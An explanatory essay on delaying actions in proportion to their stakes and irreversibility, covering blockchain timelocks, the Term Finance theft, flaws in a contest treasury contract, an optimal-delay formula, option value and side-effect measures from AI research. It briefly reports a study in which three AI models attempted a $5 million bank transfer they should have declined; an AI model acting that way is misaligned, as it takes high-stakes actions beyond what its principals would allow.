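# Scaling delays with the stakes and irreversibility of an action

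## What a stakes-scaled delay is and how it works

A stakes-scaled delay is a rule that makes an action wait longer before taking effect the more damage it could do. For example, a bank might let a small transfer through at once but hold a large one for a day. A company can apply the same kind of rule to an AI agent, an AI model that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. The agent can edit drafts freely, but its request to delete a database waits for some hours. The delay gives people time to discover a mistake or a theft while it is still easy to stop.

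A *delay* is a fixed wait between the request for an action and the moment it takes effect, during which somebody can cancel it. The *stakes* of an action are the loss if it turned out to be wrong, minus whatever the loser could recover. If a firm wires $10,000 to the wrong account and can get $8,000 of it back, the stakes are $2,000. The stakes therefore depend partly on whether the action can be undone. Moving a file to another folder is *reversible* because anyone can move it back. Cancelling a booked flight is *compensable* because the traveller can buy another ticket, though at a cost. An *irreversible* action allows neither remedy. Payments on a blockchain, a transaction record that many computers keep jointly, are usually irreversible because there is no bank that can take the money back. Much of the practical work on delays therefore comes from blockchains, where programmers call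 the software that enforces a delay a *timelock*.

### From request to execution

OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller*, the manual for a widely used timelock, divides the life of an action into four states. An action begins as "unset". An account with the proposer role schedules it, which starts a timer and moves the action to "waiting". When the timer runs out, the action is "ready", and an account with the executor role can run it, which moves it to "done". Until the action is done, a *canceller*, a person or program with the power to stop a waiting action, can return it to "unset". To try again, a proposer has to reschedule the action and wait out the full delay.

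Scheduling an action also gives notice of it. According to the documentation for Hyperlane, a project that connects separate blockchains and uses OpenZeppelin's timelock, anyone can see a scheduled action and decode exactly what it would do. The timelock computes a fingerprint from the action's target, instructions and amount, and runs only an action that matches it. A proposer therefore cannot show reviewers one action and execute another.

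Publishing a request and then waiting protects people only if somebody learns of the request, reads it closely enough to recognise the harm, and has the power to stop it. Term Finance, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, lost about $8.5 million in August 2026 with a delay in place. According to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million to governance* (2026), Term promised in its documentation a seven-day timelock and a depositor veto over waiting changes. Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, traced the theft through the public record. On 17 August a stranger deposited half an ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), worth roughly $1,200, and proposed a change to the main vault. The proposal was public for six days and contained the address of the attacker's payout program six times, but no depositor objected. Twelve seconds after voting closed, the attacker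 executed it. The first instruction set the seven-day timelock behind the vote to zero, and the later ones emptied the vault.

Analysts disagree about what went wrong during those six days. Sawinyh argues that depositors could have vetoed the proposal but nobody was reading the queue. BlockSec, a security firm, argues in *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) that there was no working way to cancel. Voting required a separate token that almost no depositor had taken out. The voting program counted only the tokens that existed when the proposal was made, and the attacker held about 91% of them. If BlockSec is right, a depositor who read the proposal on its second day could not have voted it down, and Term had appointed no guardian to step in.

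A case from the same week ended better. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance spotted a suspicious proposal aimed at the treasury of a DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, which runs its funds by votes on a blockchain). The treasury held about $1.2 million, and fewer than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect. Binance helped to stop it. This is Binance's own account of its success, but it shows that the delay was useful only because a monitor was running that day and enough time remained to act on its alarm.

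A delay also gives people time to leave. OpenZeppelin gives this as a main reason for timelocks, since users who dislike a coming change can withdraw their money before it takes effect. Depositors in a vault can do this if they notice the change in time, but an organisation that wants to stop its own pending payment has to cancel it.

### Delay and approval

A delayed action takes effect after the waiting period unless somebody stops it, whereas an action that needs approval stays blocked until somebody allows it. If nobody responds, the delay provides no protection, and the approval rule blocks every action, including legitimate ones.

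On Sawinyh's reading of Term's rules, its designers had a decent reason to treat silence as consent. Managers of such vaults change settings constantly and depositors hardly ever vote, so requiring a minimum turnout would have blocked those changes. But under this design, a thief's proposal passes as easily as a manager's when depositors don't vote.

Approval can fail because the approvers are mistaken or a thief has their keys. Blockchain organisations often keep funds in a multi-signature wallet, which pays only after several key holders have signed. Hyperlane warns that an attacker who gains control of enough keys can still act immediately. It recommends adding a timelock, so that an approved action has to wait where others can see it before it takes effect.

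### Flat delays and tiers

Hyperlane recommends a flat minimum delay of one day for every change that a system's owners make to it. OpenZeppelin's timelock also enforces a single minimum for all actions, though a proposer may choose a longer delay for a particular action. A flat rule suits decisions that are, in Hyperlane's phrase, "important but rarely time-sensitive". Hyperlane advises against timelocks for anything that must happen immediately during an emergency.

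Nearly every payment that a treasury makes is legitimate, so nearly every wait is a *false hold*, a delay on an action nobody needed to stop. Suppose a treasury makes 50 payments a month: 40 trivial ones, seven small, two substantial and one very large. A flat seven-day delay, long enough to review the very large payment carefully, adds up to 350 payment-days of waiting. The total falls to 18 if the trivial payments go through at once, the small ones wait a day, the substantial ones two days and the very large one seven. The very large payment gets the same scrutiny as before, but the treasury has less time to catch errors in the other 49.

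Each class of actions that gets the same delay is a *tier*, and the amount or property at which an action moves into a higher tier is a *threshold*. A tiered design has four parts:

- An assessment of stakes, made before the action happens, when nobody yet knows whether it is wrong.
- A *schedule*, the rule that turns the assessment into a length of delay.
- A record of past actions, so that the system can take account of what an actor has already done. Where the record is a running total of the amount or risk used so far, it is a *ledger*.
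- A canceller.

A flat delay needs only the canceller. The other three parts become necessary when different actions get different delays, and each part gives an attacker a new target.

### A treasury with four tiers

A small program shows how the parts work together. In December 2025, CodeHawks, a platform where programmers compete to find faults in code, ran a contest on a treasury contract (a blockchain program that holds and moves funds). The contest page, CodeHawks' *MultiSig Timelock* (2025), describes a multi-signature wallet of about 200 lines, with extra protection for large payments. The contest was a beginners' exercise. Documentation from the company Cyfrin describes such contests as practice on code contributed by the community, with experience points for prizes. No real treasury depended on the result, but the design is complete enough to study, and many reviewers analyzed it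 publicly.

CodeHawks' *Timelock Bypass via Transaction Splitting Allows Instant Large Withdrawals* (2025) reproduces the few lines of code that define the schedule. The dollar values below use the ether price of $1,526 shown on 3 December 2026 above Wise's cryptocurrency news story *XRPL operators abort on-chain lending at the eleventh hour* (2026).

| Payment | Wait | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
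| Under 1 ETH | None | Under $1,500 |
| From 1 ETH to just under 10 ETH | One day | $1,500 to $15,000 |
| From 10 ETH to just under 100 ETH | Two days | $15,000 to $153,000 |
| 100 ETH or more | Seven days | $153,000 or more |

Suppose the treasury owes a supplier 40 ETH, about $61,000. At noon on Monday, the wallet's owner proposes the payment. Only the owner can do this, as CodeHawks' *Signer role cannot propose transactions despite README stating otherwise* (2025) pointed out. The contract stores the recipient, the amount, the time of the proposal and a count of confirmations that starts at zero. It also gives notice of the proposal by writing an entry to the blockchain's public log, as shown in the code reprinted in CodeHawks' *Timelock bypass through transaction splitting*.

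Three signers then have to confirm. Suppose the third confirms on Monday evening, and one of them requests the payment on Tuesday. CodeHawks' *A signer will not have a chance to review/revoke his confirmation* (2025) describes the checks that follow. The contract first checks that there are enough confirmations. It then adds the two-day wait for 40 ETH to the time of the proposal, which gives noon on Wednesday, and rejects the request because it is too early. From noon on Wednesday, the same request succeeds. The contract checks that the wallet holds 40 ETH, marks the payment as executed so that nobody can run it twice, and sends the money.

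The wallet thus combines approval with delay, but the clock starts at the proposal, regardless of when the approval arrives. If the third signer confirms at 11:59 on Wednesday, the money can leave a minute later. *Timelock delay starts at proposal instead of confirmation*, a finding that CodeHawks published from the same contest, argues that this defeats the purpose, because people tend to ignore a payment that nobody has authorised yet. The original rule does delay honest payments less, because signers can confirm during the wait. But a warning matters most just after the third confirmation, and the contract can leave no time to act on one. One proposed repair restarts the clock at every confirmation, so a fourth signer who confirms late pushes an honest payment back by two more days. A better repair starts the clock at the third confirmation and resets it only if a signer withdraws a confirmation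 and the count falls below three.

Suppose that on Tuesday a signer notices the supplier's address is wrong. The contract has no cancel function. Signers can revoke their own confirmations, and if fewer than three remain, the money isn't sent. But the proposal remains permanently, as CodeHawks' *Missing Transaction Cancellation Functionality* (2025) explains, and three confirmations at any later date would revive it.

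That omission does the most harm in the case for which the designers included the longest delay. CodeHawks' *Timelock Delays Can Be Bypassed Through Transaction Smurfing* reports that the project's description justifies the seven days as time for stakeholders to intervene if an attacker controls enough signers to approve a payment. But if a thief controls three of a wallet's five signers, the two honest signers can revoke only their own confirmations, which the thief does not need, so they cannot stop the payment during those seven days.

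Adding a cancel function raises the question of who can use it. *Missing Transaction Cancellation Functionality* sketches code that gives it to the owner. But only the owner can propose payments, so whoever makes a fraudulent proposal controls the owner's account and would also control cancellation. Requiring a majority vote of the signers also fails once a thief controls three of the five. CodeHawks' *No emergency cancel mechanism for proposed high-risk transactions* (2025) sketches a version that lets any single signer cancel. This works as long as one honest signer is available, but it also lets one hostile signer block every payment. That seems the better risk for a treasury, since the organisation can usually make a blocked payment later but can seldom recover a stolen one.

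Even with a good canceller, the contract would leave open two questions that arise for any tiered design. One is how to determine what is at stake. This contract uses only the amount of ether in the payment, which can be misleading even for plain payments. A payment of 40 ETH was worth about $95,000 on the day of the Term theft and $61,000 in early December, but the contract would have delayed it for two days on both dates. The amount of ether can also fail to reflect the stakes at all. CodeHawks' *Timelock Bypass via Transaction Value Manipulation* (2025) describes a request that moves no ether but instructs the wallet to transfer all its other tokens. The contract puts that request in the lowest tier, which has no delay.

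The contest's reviewers found that someone could avoid the delay by splitting the payment. The contract applies its schedule to each payment separately and keeps no running total, so the 40 ETH could leave immediately in 41 pieces of just under 1 ETH.

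## How much longer a higher-stakes action should wait

The treasury contract in the CodeHawks contest raises its delay in steps, up to seven days. To judge those steps, a designer has to compare the harm from an extra hour of waiting with the loss that hour is likely to prevent. The harm stays about the same from hour to hour, but the protection shrinks because reviewers catch many bad actions early, leaving fewer to catch later. The delay should end when another hour would do more harm than it is likely to prevent.

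### A formula for the delay

The derivation here is original, and its numbers are illustrative. It needs four quantities:

- p, the probability that an action is bad (a mistake or a theft)
- L, the stakes, or unrecoverable loss
- c, the cost of waiting for one hour
- λ (the Greek letter lambda), the rate at which reviewers discover and cancel bad actions

Suppose reviewers have the same chance of stopping a bad action in every hour that it waits. If they stop bad actions at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that one survives d hours is e^(−λd). If λ is 0.125, reviewers take eight hours on average to stop a bad action. About 37% of bad actions survive eight hours, 5% survive a day and 0.25% survive two days.

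The expected cost of a delay of d hours is the cost of waiting plus the expected loss from bad actions that slip through:

c·d + p·L·e^(−λd)

One more hour adds c to the first term and removes about λ·p·L·e^(−λd) from the second. The total is lowest where these two amounts are equal, which gives

d = ln(λpL/c) / λ

where ln is the natural logarithm. When λpL is no more than c, even the first hour costs more than it saves, and the best delay is zero.

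Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad, an hour's wait costs $5 and λ is 0.125.

| Unrecoverable loss | Best delay | Expected cost with no delay | Expected cost with the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | None | $40 | $40 |
| $100,000 | 7 hours | $100 | $77 |
| $1 million | 26 hours | $1,000 | $169 |
| $10 million | 44 hours | $10,000 | $261 |

Each tenfold rise in the loss adds about 18 hours to the wait, because every 18 hours of review removes nine-tenths of the bad actions still in the queue and so offsets the larger loss. A flat delay of 44 hours would suit the $10 million payment, but it would raise the expected cost of the $100,000 payment to $221, more than twice the cost with no delay.

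The logarithm also makes rough estimates tolerable, which helps because nobody can measure the stakes exactly before an action happens. If a designer estimates L or p at half its true value, the delay is about five and a half hours too short.

Deciding how long to test a program before releasing it is a problem of the same form, and software engineers had solved it by about 1980. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, restate Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto's rule. It applies when testing costs a fixed amount per unit of time, a fault costs less to fix before release than after it, and the number of faults found levels off exponentially. The best testing time is then (1/b)·ln(ab/C), where a is the expected number of faults, b is the rate of finding each one, and C is the cost of testing per unit of time divided by the saving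 from fixing a fault early. With b as λ and the total possible saving as pL, this is the delay formula. Under this rule, it is also best to release the program immediately if testing costs too much. One difference is that testers work throughout the testing period, whereas a payment can sit in a queue for a week without anyone looking at it.

### What makes the schedule steeper or flatter

A constant $5 an hour suits costs that hardly depend on the size of the payment, such as the time an employee spends answering a supplier who asks where the money is. Lost interest grows with the payment. At 5% a year, $1 million earns about $5.70 an hour and $10 million about $57. If interest is the only cost of waiting, c rises in proportion to L, so the two cancel inside the logarithm and the best delay is about 25 hours for a payment of any size.

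Reversibility still matters in that case. If the payer could recover 90% of a mistaken payment, the stakes would fall to a tenth of the amount while the interest stayed the same, and the best delay would drop to about six hours. Delaying a payment probably carries both a fixed hourly cost and interest in most cases. If the fixed cost is $5 an hour, the best delay is about six hours at $100,000, 20 at $1 million and 24 at $10 million, and it never passes 25, so a treasury with costs like these needs a schedule that levels off.

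Large payments may also attract attention sooner, in which case they may need a shorter delay. If reviewers take an average of two hours to stop a bad $10 million payment and eight hours to stop a bad $1 million payment, the best delay is 14 hours for the larger payment and 26 hours for the smaller one. A finance director may well look at the biggest item in the queue first, but relying on this would be rash, since nobody stopped the proposal that emptied Term Finance's main vault.

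The exponential curve has a more serious weakness. It assumes that a bad action still waiting on the third day is as easy to spot as one that arrived an hour ago. In practice the survivors are likely to be the well-disguised ones, which gives detection a long tail. A simple curve with this property puts the surviving share after d hours at 1/(1 + d/8). Detection starts at the same rate as before, but 14% of bad actions survive two days instead of 0.25%. The best delay becomes

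d = 8 × (√(pL/8c) − 1)

so it grows roughly with the square root of the loss. The threshold stays at $40,000, and the waits are five hours at $100,000, 32 at $1 million and 118, almost five days, at $10 million. More generally, if the surviving share falls in proportion to 1/d^k for some positive k, the best delay grows roughly as L^(1/(1+k)).

The choice of curve matters most for the longest delays. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum and reports the results back to it, gives challengers about 6.4 days to dispute each report. With the illustrative costs above, the exponential curve gives a delay that long only when almost $9 trillion is at stake, while the long-tailed curve gives it at about $16 million. According to Arbitrum's documentation, the period has to outlast congestion and other problems on Ethereum that could delay a challenge, which is a reason to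 expect a long tail. The documentation also acknowledges that a fixed period may make low-value transactions "overly secure at the cost of efficiency".

Many organisations have nobody watching the queue continuously. Suppose an employee reads it once a day and catches 90% of the bad payments in it. As a delay grows from one whole number of days to the next, its cost and the chance that it includes another reading both rise at steady rates, so the best delay is always a whole number of days. A one-day wait costs $120, which is worth paying when the possible loss is above about $133,000. If each further reading catches 90% of what the earlier ones missed, a second day pays for itself above $1.33 million and a third above $13.3 million. That catch rate is optimistic for later readings, because the employee may well miss the same forgery twice.

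With a daily reading, the delay thus rises by one day for each tenfold increase in the stakes. The contest contract follows that pattern in its first three tiers, at much lower amounts, and then jumps to seven days at 100 ETH. At one day per tenfold rise, only a payment of 1 million ETH, about $1.5 billion, would wait seven days. The jump could still make sense if detection sometimes takes much longer than usual, or if signers are sometimes away for most of a week.

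If nobody looks at the queue, λ is zero and so is the best delay, because waiting costs money and prevents nothing. This applies to Term whether nobody was reading the queue, as Sawinyh says, or depositors could not cancel, as BlockSec says, since a longer delay would have fixed neither problem.

Slower detection can therefore call for either a longer delay or none. For the $1 million payment, the best delay is about five hours if detection takes one hour on average. It peaks at about 74 hours when detection also takes 74, and is back to zero by the time detection takes 200. Paying for faster review is often better than waiting longer. For example, cutting average detection time from eight hours to four lowers the expected cost of the $1 million payment from $169 to $98, before the cost of the extra reviewing.

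### Irreversibility and the value of keeping a choice open

Irreversibility enters the formula through L, since a loss that nobody can undo counts in full. Economists make a similar point with *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open while information arrives. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) describes an example that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used in 1974. The authorities must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it before they know what it is worth. They can still allow logging later if they preserve the forest now, but they cannot reverse a decision to clear it. Arrow and Fisher argued that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be adjusted for the options it destroys, and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Economists call this extra reason for caution the *irreversibility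 effect*.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Pindyck's 1990 paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives an example. A factory costs $800, has no resale value and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50 with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm gives up a year's sales. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the firm should build at once.

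A smaller example separates the value of waiting from the value of being able to undo an action. Suppose an action gains $100 or loses $90 with equal probability:

- Acting now is worth 50 − 45 = $5.
- Waiting to learn which outcome would follow, at a cost of $5, is worth 50 − 5 = $45, because the decision-maker drops the action if the news is bad.
- Acting now with the right to undo the action at a cost of u is worth 50 − u/2.

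The comparison is the same as in the delay formula, with waiting costing $5 and acting first carrying a 50% chance of having to pay u, the loss that remains after the repair. Acting now is better if the decision-maker can undo the action for less than $10, but waiting is better by $40 if the action is irreversible. Making an action reversible can therefore be better than delaying it. A company that keeps deleted databases in storage for a month can let an AI agent delete one immediately and delay only the final erasure, as long as somebody would notice the database was missing within the month.

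Economists disagree about whether the environmental and business versions of option value measure the same thing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two are formally equivalent, since postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes the proof and splits the business version into a value of information and a separate value of postponement. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, also distinguishes the value of learning from the net value of postponing.

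In the example with gains of $100 and losses of $90, somebody who waits and learns nothing can expect $5 from acting afterwards, while somebody who learns the outcome can expect $50. The information is therefore worth $45, or a net $40 after subtracting the $5 cost of waiting. A designer needs the net figure because a delay imposes its cost whether or not anybody learns anything.

The size of option value varies a good deal in practice. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found in simulations that a firm should often wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues. They found that option value favoured conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Similarly,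 a better estimate of L may change the schedule for payment delays more than refining the theory would.

If a designer has already subtracted the recoverable part from L, adding a further premium for irreversibility would count it twice. A better reason to raise L is the risk of bankruptcy. In the formula, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 million counts the same as a certain loss of $10,000, but losing $10 million would bankrupt an organisation that owns only that much. Doubling L to reflect this adds about five and a half hours to the delay. Sunstein also describes a kind of irreversible harm that money measures poorly, such as the extinction of a species. Neither his account nor the delay formula provides a rule for such harm, so someone has to judge how long to delay an action that could, for example, destroy the only copy of an archive.

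Waiting creates an option only if the decision-maker can act on what they learn in the meantime. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that a real option requires a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful decision later. A timelock with no working cancel function does not meet these requirements.

In the same model, a firm can pay for a limited pilot instead of waiting passively. It can still abandon the project, as it could if it waited, but it also learns how AI would work in its own organisation, which it would not learn by waiting. A treasury can similarly send a supplier $10 before it sends $1 million. The test payment would expose a mistyped address within minutes, but it would do little against a thief posing as the supplier, who would simply confirm that the $10 had arrived.

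### When waiting is the dangerous choice

The main objection to delaying higher-stakes actions longer is that inaction can also be irreversible. A buyer can lose a purchase by delaying the deposit, and thieves can empty a vault before anyone repairs it. Sunstein (2003) raises this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risk would rule out all of them.

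In climate policy, option value can support opposite conclusions. Sunstein reports that the US judge Richard Posner used it to argue for early cuts in emissions, because greenhouse gases are practically impossible to remove once they accumulate. Other writers used it to argue for waiting, because a country cannot recover what it spends on pollution controls. The OECD chapter counts both the accumulated gases and the spending as irreversible. Sunstein suggests comparing the likelihood and size of the losses on each side, and on that basis he thought the climate losses were large enough to justify spending more on emissions cuts.

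The delay formula allows the same comparison if c includes the chance that waiting causes a permanent loss. Suppose programmers find a flaw in a vault holding $10 million and propose a repair. The repair has a one-in-1,000 chance of being an attack that would empty the vault, so the basic formula gives a delay of 44 hours. The first hour of that wait prevents about $1,250 of expected loss. But a thief could find the original flaw in the meantime. If the chance of this is more than about one in 8,000 per hour, waiting does more harm than good from the start. This supports giving urgent repairs their own route, and it fits Hyperlane's advice against timelocks on emergency actions.

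So the objection refutes the rule that irreversible actions should always wait longer, but it does not refute the method. It makes the method harder to apply, because losses from waiting are easy to overlook. A firm can count the money a thief takes, but it may never find out that it lost a customer because of slow payments. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually and sometimes removes the chance to act.

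In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to how long a wait would be best, for people now alive, before anyone launches superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. Waiting gives researchers time to lower the risk that the AI kills everyone. But about 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would let medicine prevent most such deaths. In most of the cases he models, the best wait is no more than a few years. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, just as very fast and very slow detection both shorten the delay on a payment.

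The result depends heavily on whose losses count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, but notes that very long delays can be best if future generations count too. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the acceleration that Bostrom's paper mostly favours abhorrent in present circumstances. The same dispute arises on a smaller scale in a treasury when its managers bear the cost of waiting and its depositors bear the losses from theft. Managers who set the delay alone are likely to make it too short.

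Bostrom also finds that responding to test results, by launching early when tests go well and holding back when they go badly, does better than any fixed launch date. The same applies to a payment when reviewers can learn more than that nobody has objected. Suppose a $1 million payment is due to wait 26 hours, and a clerk phones the supplier on a known number. If the answer cuts the probability of a bad payment from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the payment should go out immediately. If the supplier sounds confused and the probability rises to one in 100, the payment should wait about 18 hours longer.

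## Assessing stakes before the action happens

The delay formula needs an estimate of the unrecoverable loss before anyone knows whether the action is a mistake. The estimate can be rough, but it should not assign zero loss to a request that could empty a wallet.

### Measuring size

The simplest measure is *face value*, the amount stated in the request. A program can read it without judgment, and it works well for plain payments in a stable currency. If the currency's price changes, the program also needs a current price, and whoever supplies that price gains some control over the delay. A thief who could give the contest treasury's software a false ether price of $15 would make a payment of about $150,000 look like one of $1,500. Using the highest price of the past week makes this harder.

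Face value also doesn't reflect how much the holder can afford to lose. A loss of $10,000 hardly matters to a large company but could wipe out a household's savings. Measuring a payment as a share of the holder's assets accounts for this difference. If the holder keeps everything in one currency, the share also stays the same when that currency's price changes. A fixed threshold can miss a total loss. In the contest treasury, the seven-day delay starts at 100 ETH, so a wallet holding 60 ETH could lose everything after two days.

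Measuring a withdrawal as a share of the total has its own weaknesses. One percent of a $2 billion fund is $20 million. A thief can also make a theft look small by enlarging the total first. If a vault holds $1 million and the thief deposits another $9 million, taking the original million is a withdrawal of only 10%. Dividing by the vault's lowest balance of the past week prevents this. A careful design calculates one delay from the amount and another from the share, then applies the longer one.

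Neither measure works for an action that costs nothing itself but makes a later loss possible. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a payment card with a limit of $500 a day, and an accountant reads the statement every 30 days. The agent could misspend $15,000 before anybody noticed. The stakes are the daily limit multiplied by the days until discovery, so the company can reduce them to $3,000 by having the accountant read the statement every six days.

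An assessor can list what the actor could do after the action that it could not do before, and rate the action by the largest loss that could result. For the proposal that emptied Term Finance's main vault, the list would have included draining the whole vault, since the first instruction removed the delay that protected it. Calls that transfer control in this way usually need separate rules. For everyday permissions, the largest possible loss is often too pessimistic a measure. Resetting an administrator's password could in theory lead to the loss of the whole company, but if every such reset goes into the top tier, people will wait days for routine repairs. Spending limits and expiry dates help because they limit the possible loss.

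### Dry runs and simulation

A *dry run* reports what an action would do without doing it. For example, a database can provisionally delete rows, count them and then restore them. The blockchain equivalent is *transaction simulation*, in which a wallet or security service runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the current records and lists every change in balance. For the CodeHawks request that moved no ether, the list would show the wallet's balances of other tokens dropping to zero.

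A simulation reflects conditions at the time it runs, but a delay can postpone the action by a week. In the meantime, the owner of a program that the payment passes through may change how it works. A timelock that fixes the instructions in advance does not prevent changes to the programs they call. Running the simulation again just before execution, and restarting the wait if the result is worse, removes most of this risk.

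An attacker can also write a program that checks for signs of a simulation, such as an unrealistic timestamp, and behaves harmlessly until the real run. Simulations also miss losses that come later. Permission to spend tokens next month doesn't change today's balances, and no simulation shows what the recipient of an email will do with it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?*, a study of whether people can reverse AI agents' actions, that even a database query starting with SELECT, the command for reading data, can change data through a function it calls.

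An action can fail in a dry run for a reason unrelated to its safety. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should. Three of the models tried to make a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money. A dry run would have shown no loss, but the same request could have been ruinous after the next large deposit.

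A simulated loss is therefore good evidence of high stakes, but a simulation that shows no loss is weaker evidence of low stakes. It makes sense to move an action to a higher tier automatically when a simulation shows a loss, but to require a reason beyond the simulation before moving it to a lower one.

### Whether anyone can undo it

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a mathematical theory of AI agents that change course partway through a task, gives the strictest definition of a reversible action. It calls an action reversible if a second action returns the world exactly to its earlier state, and irreversible if compensation is impossible or too burdensome. Whether an action is compensable or irreversible therefore depends on how much of a burden the person who bears the loss is willing to accept.

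Waghmare and Sufi give three practical conditions for exactly reversing an action. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent who acted must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. A log of deleted file names fails the first condition because it does not contain the files. A message that its sender later deletes from a public channel usually fails the third.

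Most actions pass from one class to another as time goes by. The periods below are typical ones, and they vary between services.

| Action | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | Reversible while the file is in a recycle bin, often for 30 days | Compensable if somebody can recreate the file, otherwise irreversible |
| Sending an email | Reversible for some seconds if the service holds the message back | Irreversible once somebody has read it |
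| Paying by card | Reversible until the payment settles, usually within a day or so | Compensable through a refund or a dispute, often for about 120 days |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | Sometimes replaceable while the transfer is waiting, for seconds or minutes | Irreversible unless the recipient returns the money or the token's issuer can freeze it |

The "undo" button in an email program works because the program briefly delays sending the message. Card disputes have time limits and mainly cover fraud and goods that never arrived, so a customer who bought the wrong thing depends on the shop's refund policy.

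A recovery period helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the period ends. Suppose a company deletes a $1 million archive from a service that keeps deleted files for 30 days. If there is a 95% chance that somebody notices in time and restoring the archive costs $200, the expected unrecoverable loss is 5% of $1 million plus 95% of $200, or about $50,000. With the costs used earlier, the best delay falls from 26 hours to about two. But if people open the archive only once a year, the deletion will probably go unnoticed for 30 days, and most of the original delay is still necessary.

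Undo commands are also less reliable than they look. Waghmare and Sufi tested several on made-up files and databases. In one test, an agent edited a document and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A method that removed only the agent's edit kept the colleague's paragraph. When both had edited the same line, that method stopped and left the decision to a person. In practice, it may therefore be possible to undo an edit only until somebody else starts working on the file.

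Other failures depended on details that few designers would think to check. The tested versions of Chromium and Firefox could recover an unsaved draft from a closed tab if it was in a plain text box, but Safari could not. None of the three recovered a draft from an editor with formatting. In Git, which records versions of computer code, the documented way to undo a saved change worked in ordinary cases. During a merge of two versions, it restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. The researchers chose these cases to probe for weaknesses, so the results can't be used to estimate how often undo fails in ordinary use. They are still a good reason to test a recovery procedure before assuming it lowers the stakes.

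### How researchers learned to score irreversibility

An organisation whose software takes thousands of actions a day cannot ask a person to classify each one. Attempts to automate the judgment began in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted such a program to avoid needless damage that its designers had not thought to forbid. Their standard example is a robot that breaks a vase while taking the shortest path across a room. They subtracted a penalty for side effects from the reward, so that the robot would walk round the vase but still break eggs if its job was to make an omelette.

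Earlier methods based the penalty on whether the program could return to the state it had started from. Any irreversible action then received the maximum penalty, whether the robot broke one vase or 100. Krakovna and colleagues instead measured how many possible states of the world the action puts out of reach. Their score, *relative reachability*, is

d = average over all states s of max(R(s′; s) − R(s*; s), 0)

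where s* is the state after the action, s′ is the state if the program had done nothing, and R(x; s) measures from 0 to 1 how easily the program could get from x to s.

Suppose a room contains 100 vases, and R is 1 if the robot can reach a state and 0 if it can't. At first, the robot can bring about every combination of intact and broken vases. Once it breaks one vase, it can never reach the half of those combinations in which that vase is intact, so the score is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all 100 gives almost exactly 1. The score ranks these outcomes correctly, but the tenth vase adds only about 0.001. A schedule that treated this score as a loss would hardly distinguish ten broken vases from 100.

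*Attainable utility* replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The program is given a set of extra goals besides its real one, and the score is the average change in how well it could achieve them:

d = average over all goals r of |V_r(s′) − V_r(s*)|

where V_r(x) is the most reward it could collect under goal r, starting from x. If there are 100 extra goals, each to keep one particular vase intact, and each is worth 1, breaking one vase scores 0.01 and breaking all of them scores 1. The goals need not be so well chosen. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated goals led to cautious behaviour that still got the task done, in small simulated worlds made of squares.

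The formula takes absolute values, so gains count as well as losses. An agent that acquires new permissions becomes better at achieving many goals, so its score rises even though it has damaged nothing. Relative reachability ignores such gains. For a delay system, the attainable-utility version is closer to measuring the worst outcome an action makes possible.

Both scores depend on what the action is compared with. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the comparison is with the starting state, the program has a reason to take the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it, which would be irreversible. If the comparison is with a world in which the program never acted, a program rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken in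 that world. The researchers instead compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and project both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects. The same comparison suits a payment or a repair, because its stakes depend on what would happen if it did not go ahead.

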